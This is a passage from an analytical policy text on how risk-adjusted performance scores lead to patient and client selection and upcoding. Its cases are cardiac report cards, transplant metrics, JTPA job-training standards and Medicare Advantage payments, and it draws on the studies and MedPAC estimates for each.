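| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by similar amounts in states with and without report cards, but in the states with report cards, bypass surgery went to a healthier group of patients than before. After controlling for hospital characteristics, the researchers estimated that report cards had shifted surgery towards patients who had used hospitals less, lowering average earlier hospital use among bypass patients by 4 to 5 per cent.

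Despite this selection, the chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent. The whole increase came from people who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Among those who had, bypass rates barely changed, while the use of angioplasty, which opens an artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Doctors also took longer to begin these treatments.

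The one clear benefit was that patients within each hospital became more alike in their medical histories, and teaching hospitals in the two states treated sicker heart attack patients than before. This suggests that report cards helped direct difficult cases to hospitals better able to treat them, though teaching status is only a rough sign of quality.

Overall, sicker patients did worse. Readmissions for heart failure rose among patients who had been in hospital the year before and fell slightly among healthier patients, a difference of about 2.3 percentage points. Repeat heart attacks followed the same pattern, with a gap of about half a percentage point. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant increase among sicker patients under only one of two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect.

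When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as the early studies had, the one-year death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attribute this to the selection of healthier patients, but selection may not explain the whole fall. Heart attack patients received only about a quarter of the bypass operations on elderly people, so the results for them cannot rule out better care for the other bypass patients.

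It is also unclear why sicker patients suffered so much. In the main comparison, their readmissions for heart failure rose by more than the number of lost procedures, so missed operations cannot be the whole explanation. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and general caution about invasive treatment explain the rest. When only the three neighbouring states were used for comparison, the fall in procedures was larger and the rise in readmissions smaller, but both remained. The data cover at most four years of report cards, and they warn that surgeons may improve their skills over a longer period.

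The researchers propose scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A heart attack patient would then count towards a hospital's score even if it refused to operate on her. This combines risk adjustment with a fixed cohort whose membership the surgeon does not control. California and Wisconsin had already begun to report deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust sign of selection there. This supports the proposal only weakly, because those reports used cruder data and the researchers had not expected them to affect behaviour much.

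### Whether surgeons still avoided sick patients

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* summarises a 2007 study by Laurent Glance and colleagues of 57,150 bypass patients in New York between 1997 and 1999. They calculated an observed-to-expected ratio for each of 189 surgeons, using 30 risk factors, and found no evidence that the better surgeons avoided high-risk patients. This is consistent with Dranove and colleagues, who expected poor surgeons to have the stronger motive to avoid such patients. A comparison among New York surgeons also cannot show whether all of them had become more cautious. The blog Healthcare Economist raises the possibility that surgeons with good ratios were recording their patients as high-risk more often, which would improve their ratios and make them look willing to take hard cases.

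California began publishing results for bypass surgery in 2003. Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes in California* (2010) describes research at the University of California, Davis, which found that patients scheduled for a bypass were just as ill in 2006 as in 2003. Over the same period, the death rate in the highest-risk group fell by 26 per cent. These findings suggest that surgeons did not become more reluctant to operate on very ill patients during those years, but any caution they had already adopted by 2003 would not show up in the comparison.

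*Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* describes an earlier study of Medicare patients, which also found that high-risk New Yorkers had neither lost access to bypass surgery nor had to seek it in other states. Deaths after surgery fell by 33 per cent in New York, compared with 19 per cent nationally. This comparison of death rates covers only people who had surgery, which is the weakness that Dranove and colleagues identified.

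Surgeons report more avoidance than most of these records show. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for a bypass. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, describes a New York survey that asked surgeons about two equally risky patients. One needed a bypass, for which the state published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which it did not. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risks were equal, this is good evidence that publishing results gives surgeons a motive to avoid risky patients, although they may exaggerate in a survey about a system they dislike. The review calls this avoidance the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. The strongest evidence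 that it harmed patients still comes from the first years of reporting in New York and Pennsylvania.

### Transplant programmes

Transplant programmes also choose their patients, and a poor adjusted score can bring an official review. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees American transplants, used to judge programmes on whether transplanted organs survived for a year. In July 2022 it approved two replacement measures, according to *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance* (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023). One covers the first 90 days, and the other covers the rest of the year for organs that survived that long. Both are hazard ratios, which compare a programme's rate of organ failure with the expected rate.

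The later measure also has a changing membership, because it includes only organs that survived the first 90 days. Suppose that five of 100 transplanted organs fail in the first 90 days and another five fail by the end of the year. The later failure rate is 5 out of 95, or 5.3 per cent. If three of the later failures had happened in the first 90 days instead, that rate would be 2 out of 92, or 2.2 per cent, although the same number of organs would have failed. The early failure rate would rise from 5 to 8 per cent, so a reviewer needs to look at both measures.

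Neither measure counts people who die waiting for an organ. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year without a transplant and a 75 per cent chance with one, but the model predicts 85 per cent with a transplant because her records don't show how frail she is. A transplant would improve her chances but is likely to lower the programme's score. Refusing her may be right if the organ would help someone else more, but the score gives the programme a reason to refuse her even if it wouldn't.

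*Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* argues that outcome reviews make kidney programmes avoid risk, and that this is one reason they perform few transplants between people with incompatible blood types. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the programmes' incentives, not on a comparison of whom they accepted before and after the reviews.

The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* recommends a broader measure that records deaths on the liver waiting list and removals from it, adjusts for how ill patients were when they joined, and judges programmes by intention-to-treat. The patient in the example would then count whether or not she received a liver, so refusing her would no longer protect the score. Programmes could still keep people off the list, so the statement also recommends that they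 list everyone who meets nationally agreed criteria.

### Adjusted standards in job training

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme used risk adjustment for more than 600 local centres, which had wide discretion over whom to enrol. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, explain how it worked. Each centre had to reach a standard for the share of its former trainees in work 13 weeks after leaving. In simplified form, the standard was

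$$M=m_0-\sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

where $m_0$ is a national baseline, $x_j$ is the share of the centre's trainees with characteristic $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the allowance for that characteristic. The Department of Labor estimated the allowances by regression from earlier results. In 1992–93 the baseline was 86 per cent and the allowance for people who had not finished high school was 18.4 percentage points. A centre where half the trainees were high-school dropouts therefore had a standard 9.2 points lower than an otherwise identical centre with none. Across the country, standards in 1993 ranged from 37 to 74 per cent.

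In many states, centres earned most of their award simply by meeting the standards. This gave centres just below the standards a strong reason to improve or to choose their trainees more carefully. Centres comfortably above them had little reason to do either. Awards averaged about 7 per cent of a successful centre's budget. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, note that centres could spend the awards only on training later groups, not on staff bonuses.

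The allowances changed every two years, and the one for dropouts fell to 6.6 points by 1998–99. Courty and colleagues blame much of this instability on overlapping characteristics in the regression and on political choices about which ones to include. They also cite a 1988 study by Barnow and Constantine, who had seen allowances shrink earlier in the programme and suggested that centres were learning to select people on characteristics the model left out.

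The agents' choices of whom to serve affect the data used to build the next model. Suppose every agent in the running example drops its two hard clients who score 2. The remaining hard clients average 5.33, so the scorer's next model predicts 5.33 for hard clients instead of 4. Agents that drop those two clients now score 0, while an agent that keeps all five hard clients scores −0.67. Selection no longer earns agents an advantage, but they need it to avoid a penalty.

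### Who got into the programme

*The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (Cragg, 1993) compares states that attached stronger or weaker rewards to the same kind of standards, because comparing trainees with everyone eligible would not separate staff's choices about whom to enrol from people's own choices about whether to apply. Where incentives were stronger, centres enrolled people with more work experience. Trainees' earnings also grew more in those states after adjusting for experience, and Cragg estimated that this benefit outweighed the harm from selection.

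He measured benefit by growth in earnings, which may include gains that people would have made anyway. Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, point out that the programme judged eligibility on income over just six months, so a normally well-paid worker could qualify after a short time out of work. Such a worker's earnings might recover without any training.

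Heckman and Smith also looked for selection at the step where staff had the most influence, between accepting an applicant and formally enrolling him. Only enrolled people counted towards the standards, so a centre could use the interval to find out who was likely to get a job. They found some evidence of cream-skimming at this step, but they call it suggestive. Accepted applicants could also change their minds while waiting, and the more employable ones may have been more motivated to stay.

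Courty and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study by Heckman, Smith and Taber, who found that caseworkers tended to enrol the applicants with the worst job prospects, which they attributed to a "social worker mentality". Performance standards may therefore have partly offset an existing preference for these applicants.

### How centres responded to new allowances

Courty and colleagues used three changes to the allowances in the 1990s to test whether centres responded to them. They divided each centre's trainees into an average of 291 narrow groups, such as unemployed women without a high-school diploma. They then examined how each group's share of a centre's trainees changed when its allowance changed relative to other groups' allowances.

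When a group's allowance rose by one standard deviation (about 13 percentage points), its share of trainees rose by about 0.1 percentage points relative to the average group. The researchers calculate that a rise of this size in the allowance for women would increase women's overall share by nearly 15 per cent. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because the allowance for women fell only from 7.2 to 5.0 points over the whole period. The raw totals show no obvious response to the allowances. Dropouts made up 21 per cent of people leaving the programme in both 1993 and 1998, although their allowance fell by nearly two-thirds between those years. Their unchanged share does not refute the finding, because other allowances and the supply of applicants also changed, but it suggests that the effect was modest.

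The same increase in a group's allowance lowered the employment rate of its trainees by about two points. This would happen if centres took the most promising members of each group first and then had to accept weaker ones. It is direct evidence that centres selected trainees on features the model left out. Neither this result nor the effect on enrolment was statistically significant when the researchers excluded people on welfare, which also shrank the sample.

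Courty and colleagues consider selection within groups a minor problem because two points is small beside the 43-point standard deviation in employment rates across groups. This comparison is misleading. At least three-quarters of those rates were exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that many groups contained only one or two people. About 68 per cent of trainees had jobs, so if each group were one trainee drawn at random, the standard deviation would be 47 points even with no underlying differences between groups. The two points also measure only the response to one change in an allowance, not all selection within groups.

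### Short-run scores and long-run gains

Cream-skimming, or choosing people who would do well anyway, increases the total benefit of training if those people also gain the most from it. Testing whether they do requires an estimate of what would have happened without training, and an experiment at 16 JTPA centres provided one. Staff accepted applicants as usual, and researchers then randomly assigned them to get access to the programme or to wait at least 18 months.

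In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith divided the adults in this experiment into 43 overlapping groups by age, race, education, work history and other characteristics. For each group, they compared the programme's effect on earnings with the short-run results that the government used to judge centres. The table shows how much the estimated effect changed when a group's short-run result was higher.

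| Short-run result | Women, over 18 months | Women, over 30 months | Men, over 18 months | Men, over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, per extra $1 | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| Employed on leaving, per extra 10 points | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later, per extra $10 | −$37 | −$121 | +$67 | −$208 |
| Employed 13 weeks later, per extra 10 points | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

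Nine of the 16 figures are negative and none differs from zero at the 5 per cent level, whereas all would be clearly positive if the short-run results were a good guide to how much people gained. No short-run result explained more than about 8 per cent of the variation in earnings gains between groups. Some of this weakness comes from noise in the estimated gains, which no score could have predicted. A plausible cause of the negative figures is that good training can lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

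Heckman and colleagues then estimated whether people who earned more also gained more from training. They assumed that training would not change anyone's earnings rank, so that the median earner with training would also have been the median earner without it. For women, the estimated gain over 18 months was zero in the bottom fifth, who earned nothing either way, about $800 for most of the rest, and higher in the top tenth. The pattern for men was also fairly flat. The researchers conclude that cream-skimming did little to raise or lower the total benefit of training, though they stress how imprecise their estimates are. Serving only the bottom fifth, however, would have reduced that benefit substantially.

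Cream-skimming can be harmful even if it has little effect on efficiency. The law required centres to serve people who could benefit from training and who needed it most. If two applicants would gain equally, choosing the better-off one does not reduce total earnings, but it goes against the aim of serving those most in need.

The experiment also included only people whom centres had already accepted, so it could not show how much rejected applicants would have gained. It could not show whether standards made staff work harder either, because extra effort that raised every trainee's earnings by $100 would have left the relationship between short-run results and gains unchanged.

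A centre can also improve its score by changing the service it gives. Heckman and colleagues imagine a group of people who would each gain 100 from classroom training but score 20 in the short run. With help with job hunting, they would each gain 40 and score 40. A centre that wants a high score would choose the job-hunting help, and each person would gain 60 less than from training. Risk adjustment cannot prevent this, because the expected outcome is the same whichever service the centre chooses.

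The results in the table are unadjusted averages, so they do not directly test the adjusted standards. Heckman and colleagues also review six other studies. Four agree with theirs and two are more mixed. One of the four, by Barnow in 1999, used adjusted earnings and hours from the same experiment and found that they were at best weakly related to the programme's effects. The most favourable study examined a scheme to train home health aides and found that short-run earnings and employment, adjusted or not, predicted later gains in earnings reasonably well. That scheme gave similar people the same training for one occupation, so selection and the choice of service were less able to distort the results.

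A risk-adjusted score compares a centre with other centres. Even perfect adjustment would not measure the centre's effect, because the expected rate is estimated from people who received training. If every centre raised its trainees' employment rate by 20 percentage points, the expected rate would include those 20 points and the average centre would score zero, as it would if no centre helped anybody. Measuring a centre's effect requires a comparison with people who did not receive training.

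### Negotiated targets and the return of adjustment

The Workforce Investment Act, whose programmes replaced JTPA in 2000, dropped the regression model in favour of negotiated targets. Courty and colleagues report that the change renewed concern about cream-skimming and led some analysts to call for a return to risk adjustment. Congress restored it in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Under that law, officials use a statistical model when they negotiate a state's targets, and again after the year ends to adjust for economic conditions and the people the state actually served.

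The second calculation removes an incentive that a target fixed in advance would create. If officials expect an agent to serve five easy and five hard clients, they set its target at 6. By dropping two typical hard clients, the agent scores 6.5 and beats the target by half a point. If officials recalculate the target for the eight clients the agent actually served, the target also rises to 6.5 and the gain disappears. If the two dropped clients were the ones who score 2, the agent would still beat the recalculated target by half a point.

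## Risk-adjusted payments to health insurers

A risk model helped to decide a bonus worth about 7 per cent of a job-training centre's budget. A similar model sets the government's payment to an American insurer for every older person who joins, so the insurer has much more to gain than the training centre did from finding people whose costs the model overestimates, and from adding to the medical records that the model uses.

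Medicare covers older people and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Medicare Advantage lets people join a private plan instead, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the insurer. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on these payments. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of eligible people were in private plans in 2025 and projects payments of $615 billion for 2026.

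### Why a flat payment favours healthy people

Capitation pays an insurer a fixed amount per enrolled person per period, whatever care the person uses. If the payment is $p$ and person $i$ costs $c_i$, the insurer's margin is $p-c_i$. The insurer can increase this margin by avoiding unnecessary tests and preventing illness, which is the main attraction of capitation. But it can also do so by enrolling people who would have cost little anyway.

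When Medicare began paying private plans by capitation in 1985, it set payments at 95 per cent of traditional Medicare's costs, expecting insurers to be more efficient and to share the savings. If an average person costs $10,000 in traditional Medicare, the government saves $500 by paying a plan $9,500 to cover her. But early studies, cited by Brown, Duggan and colleagues in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, found that people who switched to private plans had cost 20 to 37 per cent less than similar people who stayed. If the government pays a plan $9,500 to cover someone who would have cost $8,000 in traditional Medicare, it loses $1,500.

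Plans must accept every applicant in their area, however sick, but they can influence who applies through their advertising, their choice of doctors and extra benefits such as gym memberships. Some of the difference in who enrolls also arises without any effort by insurers, because a person who sees several specialists may not want to join a plan whose network excludes them.

Before 2004, payments depended mainly on age, sex, disability and similar factors. These factors explained about 1 per cent of the variation in medical spending, so an insurer could profit from almost anything it knew about people's health.

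### From a diagnosis to a payment

CMS now also adjusts payments for illness. It uses records from traditional Medicare to fit a regression that predicts each person's spending from demographic facts and the previous year's diagnoses. The first version grouped thousands of diagnosis codes into 70 categories, and the current one, V28, has 115, according to Healthcare Economist's *Risk Adjustment and Incentives for Upcoding in Medicare* (2024). Each category has a coefficient, which is the extra spending it predicts as a fraction of the average person's. A person's risk score is the sum of the coefficients that apply to him, with two corrections, and the payment is

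$$B\times\frac{\sum_k\beta_k}{N}\times(1-0.059).$$

Here $B$ is the plan's payment for a person of average risk, and the $\beta_k$ are the person's coefficients. The normalisation factor $N$ keeps the average score at 1 in later years. The last term is a cut of 5.9 per cent, the minimum that Congress requires because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses the example of an invented enrollee, Mr Smith. He is 73 and was treated last year for diabetes and heart failure. His plan gets $12,000 a year for a person of average risk. The second column shows what happens if the insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

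| Step | Two illnesses recorded | Morbid obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Divided by 1.067 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| Reduced by 5.9 per cent | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

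KFF prints the heart failure coefficient as 0.336, probably by mistake, since only 0.360 gives its total of 1.034.

The insurer keeps most of the payment it does not spend on Mr Smith and bears the loss if he costs more than the payment. It can gain without improving his health by enrolling him because it expects him to cost less than other men with the same risk score, or by adding a diagnosis and collecting nearly $2,000 more.

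### Selection within a risk score

Brown and colleagues studied how insurers responded when Medicare added diagnoses to its payment formula in 2004. Using a survey of people in Medicare, they compared those who joined private plans with those who stayed in traditional Medicare, before and after the change. The joiners' risk scores rose relative to those of people who stayed, which suggests that insurers were avoiding sick people less. But the joiners' costs fell relative to what their scores predicted, so insurers were now getting people who cost less than others with the same score.

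The researchers illustrate how this could cost the government more with an invented population that has equal numbers of three types of people, one healthy and two with cancer. Before adjustment, the government pays the overall average cost of 8 for each person. After adjustment, it pays 5 for each healthy person and 9.5, the average cost of the two types with cancer, for each person with cancer.

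| Type | Cost | Flat payment minus cost | Adjusted payment minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | +3 | 0 |
| Cancer, in remission | 6 | +2 | +3.5 |
| Cancer, having chemotherapy | 13 | −5 | −3.5 |

Suppose an insurer must spend 1 per person to attract healthy people, and 2 per person to attract only one of the two types of cancer patient. Under the flat payment, it attracts healthy people and makes a profit of 2 on each. After adjustment, it attracts cancer patients in remission and makes 1.5 on each. Its profit per person has fallen, but the government's overpayment per person has risen from 3 to 3.5, and the insurer now spends 2 of that on attracting each person instead of 1.

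The result depends on how much it costs insurers to identify and attract only the cancer patients in remission. If it cost more than 3.5 per person, an insurer would do better to accept everyone, and the overpayment would disappear.

The example works because costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. In the researchers' data, a plan could be overpaid by at most $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5, because a person's costs can't be negative. Among people with scores between three and four, a plan that avoided only the most expensive tenth would receive about $7,500 more per person than the rest cost. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, explained the attraction of sicker patients in a talk that Brown and colleagues quote: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

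Insurers may also have been able to predict spending better than the formula, which explained 11 per cent of the variation in the following year's spending in traditional Medicare. Reviews of the research suggested that insurers could predict at least 20 to 25 per cent. Even crude information, such as ethnicity and medical history, could help identify people likely to cost less than the payments for them. Before the change, Hispanic people cost about $1,200 less than those payments on average. Afterwards, Hispanic people with a history of congestive heart failure cost about $3,500 less.

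In the version of their article prepared for the *American Economic Review*, which published it in 2014, Brown and colleagues estimate that overpayments rose by roughly 9 per cent of average Medicare spending per person. In the working paper, *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) put total overpayments at $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8 per cent of Medicare spending. In the later version's abstract, they claim only that they found no evidence of a net reduction in overpayments. This is the safer conclusion, because CMS also raised payments to all plans during the transition, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of selection. The researchers found little or no improvement in the quality of care or in members' satisfaction.

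A skewed distribution of costs makes selection easier. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), by Steven Lieberman and Paul Ginsburg, reports that even after risk adjustment, mean spending is about three and a half times the median, and 70 per cent of people cost less than the mean. Skew alone does not cause overpayment, because a plan with a random sample of members would also have a few very expensive ones, and the average payment would cover them. The plan profits only if its members differ systematically from other people with the same scores.

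Selection can also raise later payments, because CMS fits its model to the people who remain in traditional Medicare. In the three-type example, suppose every cancer patient in remission joins a private plan. The only cancer patients left in traditional Medicare are those having chemotherapy, so the next model predicts a cost of 13 for each cancer patient. Insurers then receive 7 more than a patient in remission costs, up from 3.5. Refitting the model for job-training centres instead reduced the reward for selection.

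### Upcoding

Insurers upcode by recording extra diagnoses. The usual measure is coding intensity, which compares the diagnoses recorded for people in private plans with those that traditional Medicare would record for the same people. Some of the extra diagnoses are false, and others are true ones that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out because their pay seldom depends on them.

Even true diagnoses can lead to overpayment. Suppose ten people in every 100 have a condition that costs $1,000 a year to treat, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only five of them. The model predicts $1,000 for a person with the diagnosis and about $53 for everyone else, because five of the other 95 also have the condition. These predictions add up to the true cost of $10,000. An insurer that enrols 100 similar people and records all ten cases receives about $14,700 for the same $10,000 of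 care.

*Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) examined 697 contracts held by 193 insurers. AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, reports the paper's finding that differences in coding raised risk scores by 0.19 in 2021 and increased payments to insurers by $33 billion. UnitedHealth Group, the largest beneficiary, received 42 per cent of this increase.

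Kaiser Permanente's scores, by contrast, were below the industry average. Yet KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026) reports that Kaiser agreed to pay a record $556 million to settle allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses between 2009 and 2018, leading to about $1 billion in improper payments. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. An insurer's average score is not enough to establish whether its diagnoses are sound or fraudulent.

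Insurers find extra diagnoses mainly through health risk assessments and chart reviews. A health risk assessment is a questionnaire that many insurers reward members for completing. In a chart review, an insurer searches a member's medical records, sometimes using AI, for conditions that doctors did not report to it. Arnold Ventures (2026) cites a MedPAC finding that these two methods account for about half of coding intensity.

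Investigators found that more than 99 per cent of the chart reviews they examined had added diagnoses, according to HealthLeaders' *Medicare Advantage Insurers Face New Curbs*. A genuine check of medical records would presumably remove some too. Diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews led to an estimated $6.7 billion in payments for 2017. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* found that 62 per cent of members had at least one chart review record in 2022. The reviews raised payments for about one member in six.

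The 5.9 per cent cut is a crude defence because it applies to every plan, however it codes. If Mr Smith's insurer records only what traditional Medicare would, the cut still lowers its payment from about $11,630 to $10,943, so it is paid less because of other insurers' coding. MedPAC estimates that 16 per cent of members in 2024 were in plans that coded too little to offset the cut, while eight insurers had risk scores more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare's. Intensive coders can use the extra money to offer better benefits and attract more members. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, said this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game" (HMP Global Learning Network, *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts*).

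### MedPAC's estimates for 2026

In March 2026 MedPAC projected that Medicare would spend 14 per cent more on people in private plans that year than if they were in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. It attributed $57 billion to favourable selection, which occurs when people who join cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plan manages their care. Coding intensity added another $22 billion after the 5.9 per cent cut. Without these two effects, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

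The $57 billion therefore includes the effects of people's own choices as well as any efforts by insurers to attract members whose care costs less, and MedPAC says the available data are often not enough to separate the causes. Some of the $76 billion pays for benefits such as dental care and lower charges, so it is not an estimate of insurers' profits. People in traditional Medicare help fund those benefits without receiving them. MedPAC estimates that the extra payments add about $175 a year to the premium that everyone in Medicare pays for doctors' services.

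A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an excess of 20 per cent for 2025. It attributes most of the fall of six percentage points to the completion of V28's introduction and to new data showing that risk scores had grown more slowly than expected. Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026) reports that MedPAC's revised figure for 2025 is 17 per cent, so about half of the apparent fall came from revising the 2025 estimate. V28 may have contributed to that revision too.

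V28 removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy for insurers to exploit. MedPAC estimates that risk scores in private plans were 14 per cent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects a gap of 10 per cent for 2026, before the 5.9 per cent cut. The money available for extra benefits and lower charges reached a record in 2026, although insurers had warned that cuts would hurt members. An analysis of V28's first two years, cited by KFF, found that insurers passed on only 17 to 24 per cent of the expected payment reduction through lower benefits or higher charges.

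### The dispute over coding and selection

Insurers' supporters have used an analysis by CMS staff to challenge MedPAC's estimates of how much coding raises payments. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, contrasts CMS's estimate of 1.5 to 2 per cent with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10 per cent, and concludes that the effect is much smaller than MedPAC claims.

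The two numbers are for different payment models. CMS staff used 2022 diagnoses to calculate what the coding gap would have been if V28 had already been in force, as Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*. MedPAC's estimate of 10 per cent was for the older model, and Lieberman and Ginsburg note that CMS also found 10 per cent for 2022 under that model.

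The reduction looks so large because Congress requires the same 5.9 per cent cut under both models. In 2025 MedPAC put the coding gap at about 16 per cent before the cut and about 10 per cent after it. CMS staff found that V28 would roughly halve the gap before the cut. Half of 16 is 8, and subtracting 5.9 leaves about 2, which is about four-fifths less than the 10 per cent MedPAC found after the cut.

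MedPAC's figure of 4 per cent under V28 is for 2026 and allows for growth in coding since 2022. Lieberman and Ginsburg, like KFF, consider it broadly consistent with CMS's lower figure for 2022. Adler and colleagues add that the CMS calculation assumes insurers do not change how they code, so it probably exaggerates the effect of V28. MedPAC (2026) also warns that coding may change in later years as insurers adapt to the model.

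The industry's other argument based on CMS's actions is weaker still. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, claims that CMS rejected MedPAC's estimates by keeping the cut at 5.9 per cent, the legal minimum. But CMS has never made a larger cut, so its decision is little evidence that the minimum is enough. Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, who co-wrote the staff paper, has said that risk adjustment should not be "a source of competitive advantage", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Stop the gaming* (2026).

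A more serious objection is that the method both MedPAC and the CMS staff use to measure coding assumes that people of the same age, sex and similar circumstances are equally ill in private plans and in traditional Medicare, and attributes any difference in scores to coding. The method overstates the effect of coding if people in private plans are sicker, and understates it if they are healthier. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto, Politzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that allows for healthier and sicker people choosing different contracts.

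Even if everyone agreed about coding, most of the $76 billion would still be in dispute, because MedPAC attributes more than twice as much of it to selection as to coding. MedPAC estimates selection from people who switch from traditional Medicare, whose earlier bills show what they cost before joining a private plan. People who choose a private plan as soon as they become eligible have no such bills. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* points out that MedPAC, after separating members who died from those who survived, assumes equal selection among switchers and other members who joined in the same year. If switchers and the other members differ in other ways that affect spending, the estimate could be substantially wrong.

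AHIP supported a study by the data company Inovalon, which concluded that private plans attract people who cost more than expected. As Lieberman and Ginsburg explain, the study followed 10,287 people who joined at about 65, stayed for two years and had been insured continuously for the previous three years. We can learn little from this sample about members who are disabled, who join later or who were previously uninsured. Another Inovalon study found even stronger favourable selection among new members than MedPAC had. Lieberman and Ginsburg are not neutral either, since Ginsburg is a former vice-chair of MedPAC and they have published their own estimates of overpayment, but their criticism of the sample is sound.

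Buck also cites a report claiming that new methods nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayment in 2024, although the programme had not changed. MedPAC's *Estimating Medicare Advantage coding intensity and favorable selection* (2024) confirms that MedPAC revised both methods that year. Such a large revision is a good reason not to treat the $57 billion as exact, but it does not show that the new figure is wrong, since the old method may have missed something.

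### Excluding chart reviews and extending audits

Policymakers can stop paying for diagnoses from unreliable sources or try to recover the money afterwards. CMS will take the first approach from 2027 by ignoring diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the insurer has not connected to any visit or service. Mondaq (2026) reports that the final notice, issued in April, makes an exception for people who move from one private plan to another. Mondaq's *CMS Proposes CY 2027 Growth Rate And Changes To Risk Adjustment* (2026) quotes CMS's reasoning that some insurers may be submitting unlinked reviews in place of proper records of care.

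CMS expects the exclusion to reduce payments by 1.5 per cent. Fiedler (2026), of the Brookings Institution, notes that unlinked reviews added an estimated 1.8 per cent to risk scores in 2021. If that share has not grown much since, CMS must be assuming that insurers will recover little of the loss by other means. That may be optimistic, because unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, according to KFF, and insurers may work harder to link the unlinked ones to a visit. KIOS reports that Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, called the proposal "at least a mildly encouraging sign" but suspected that insurers would eventually find a way around it.

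CMS also tries to recover money through risk adjustment data validation audits, which check whether a person's medical record supports the diagnoses the insurer was paid for. The audits cover only a small sample of each contract's members, so how much CMS can recover depends on whether it can extrapolate from the sample. Suppose auditors check 100 of a contract's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $200. The insurer owes $20,000 if CMS can recover only the overpayments it found, but $10 million if it can apply the average to all members. Having to repay $20,000 would barely deter upcoding, even if auditors caught every false diagnosis in the sample.

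In a 2023 rule (*Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*), CMS decided to extrapolate and not to apply a "fee-for-service adjuster", which would reduce what insurers owe to allow for unsupported diagnoses in traditional Medicare. Suppose a real case of some illness costs $1,000, but one in ten recorded cases in traditional Medicare is false and costs nothing. The model then predicts $900 per recorded case. If auditors remove every false case from a private plan, the plan receives $900 for patients who each cost $1,000. This argument for an adjuster is valid in principle, but how much it matters depends on how common such errors are in traditional Medicare.

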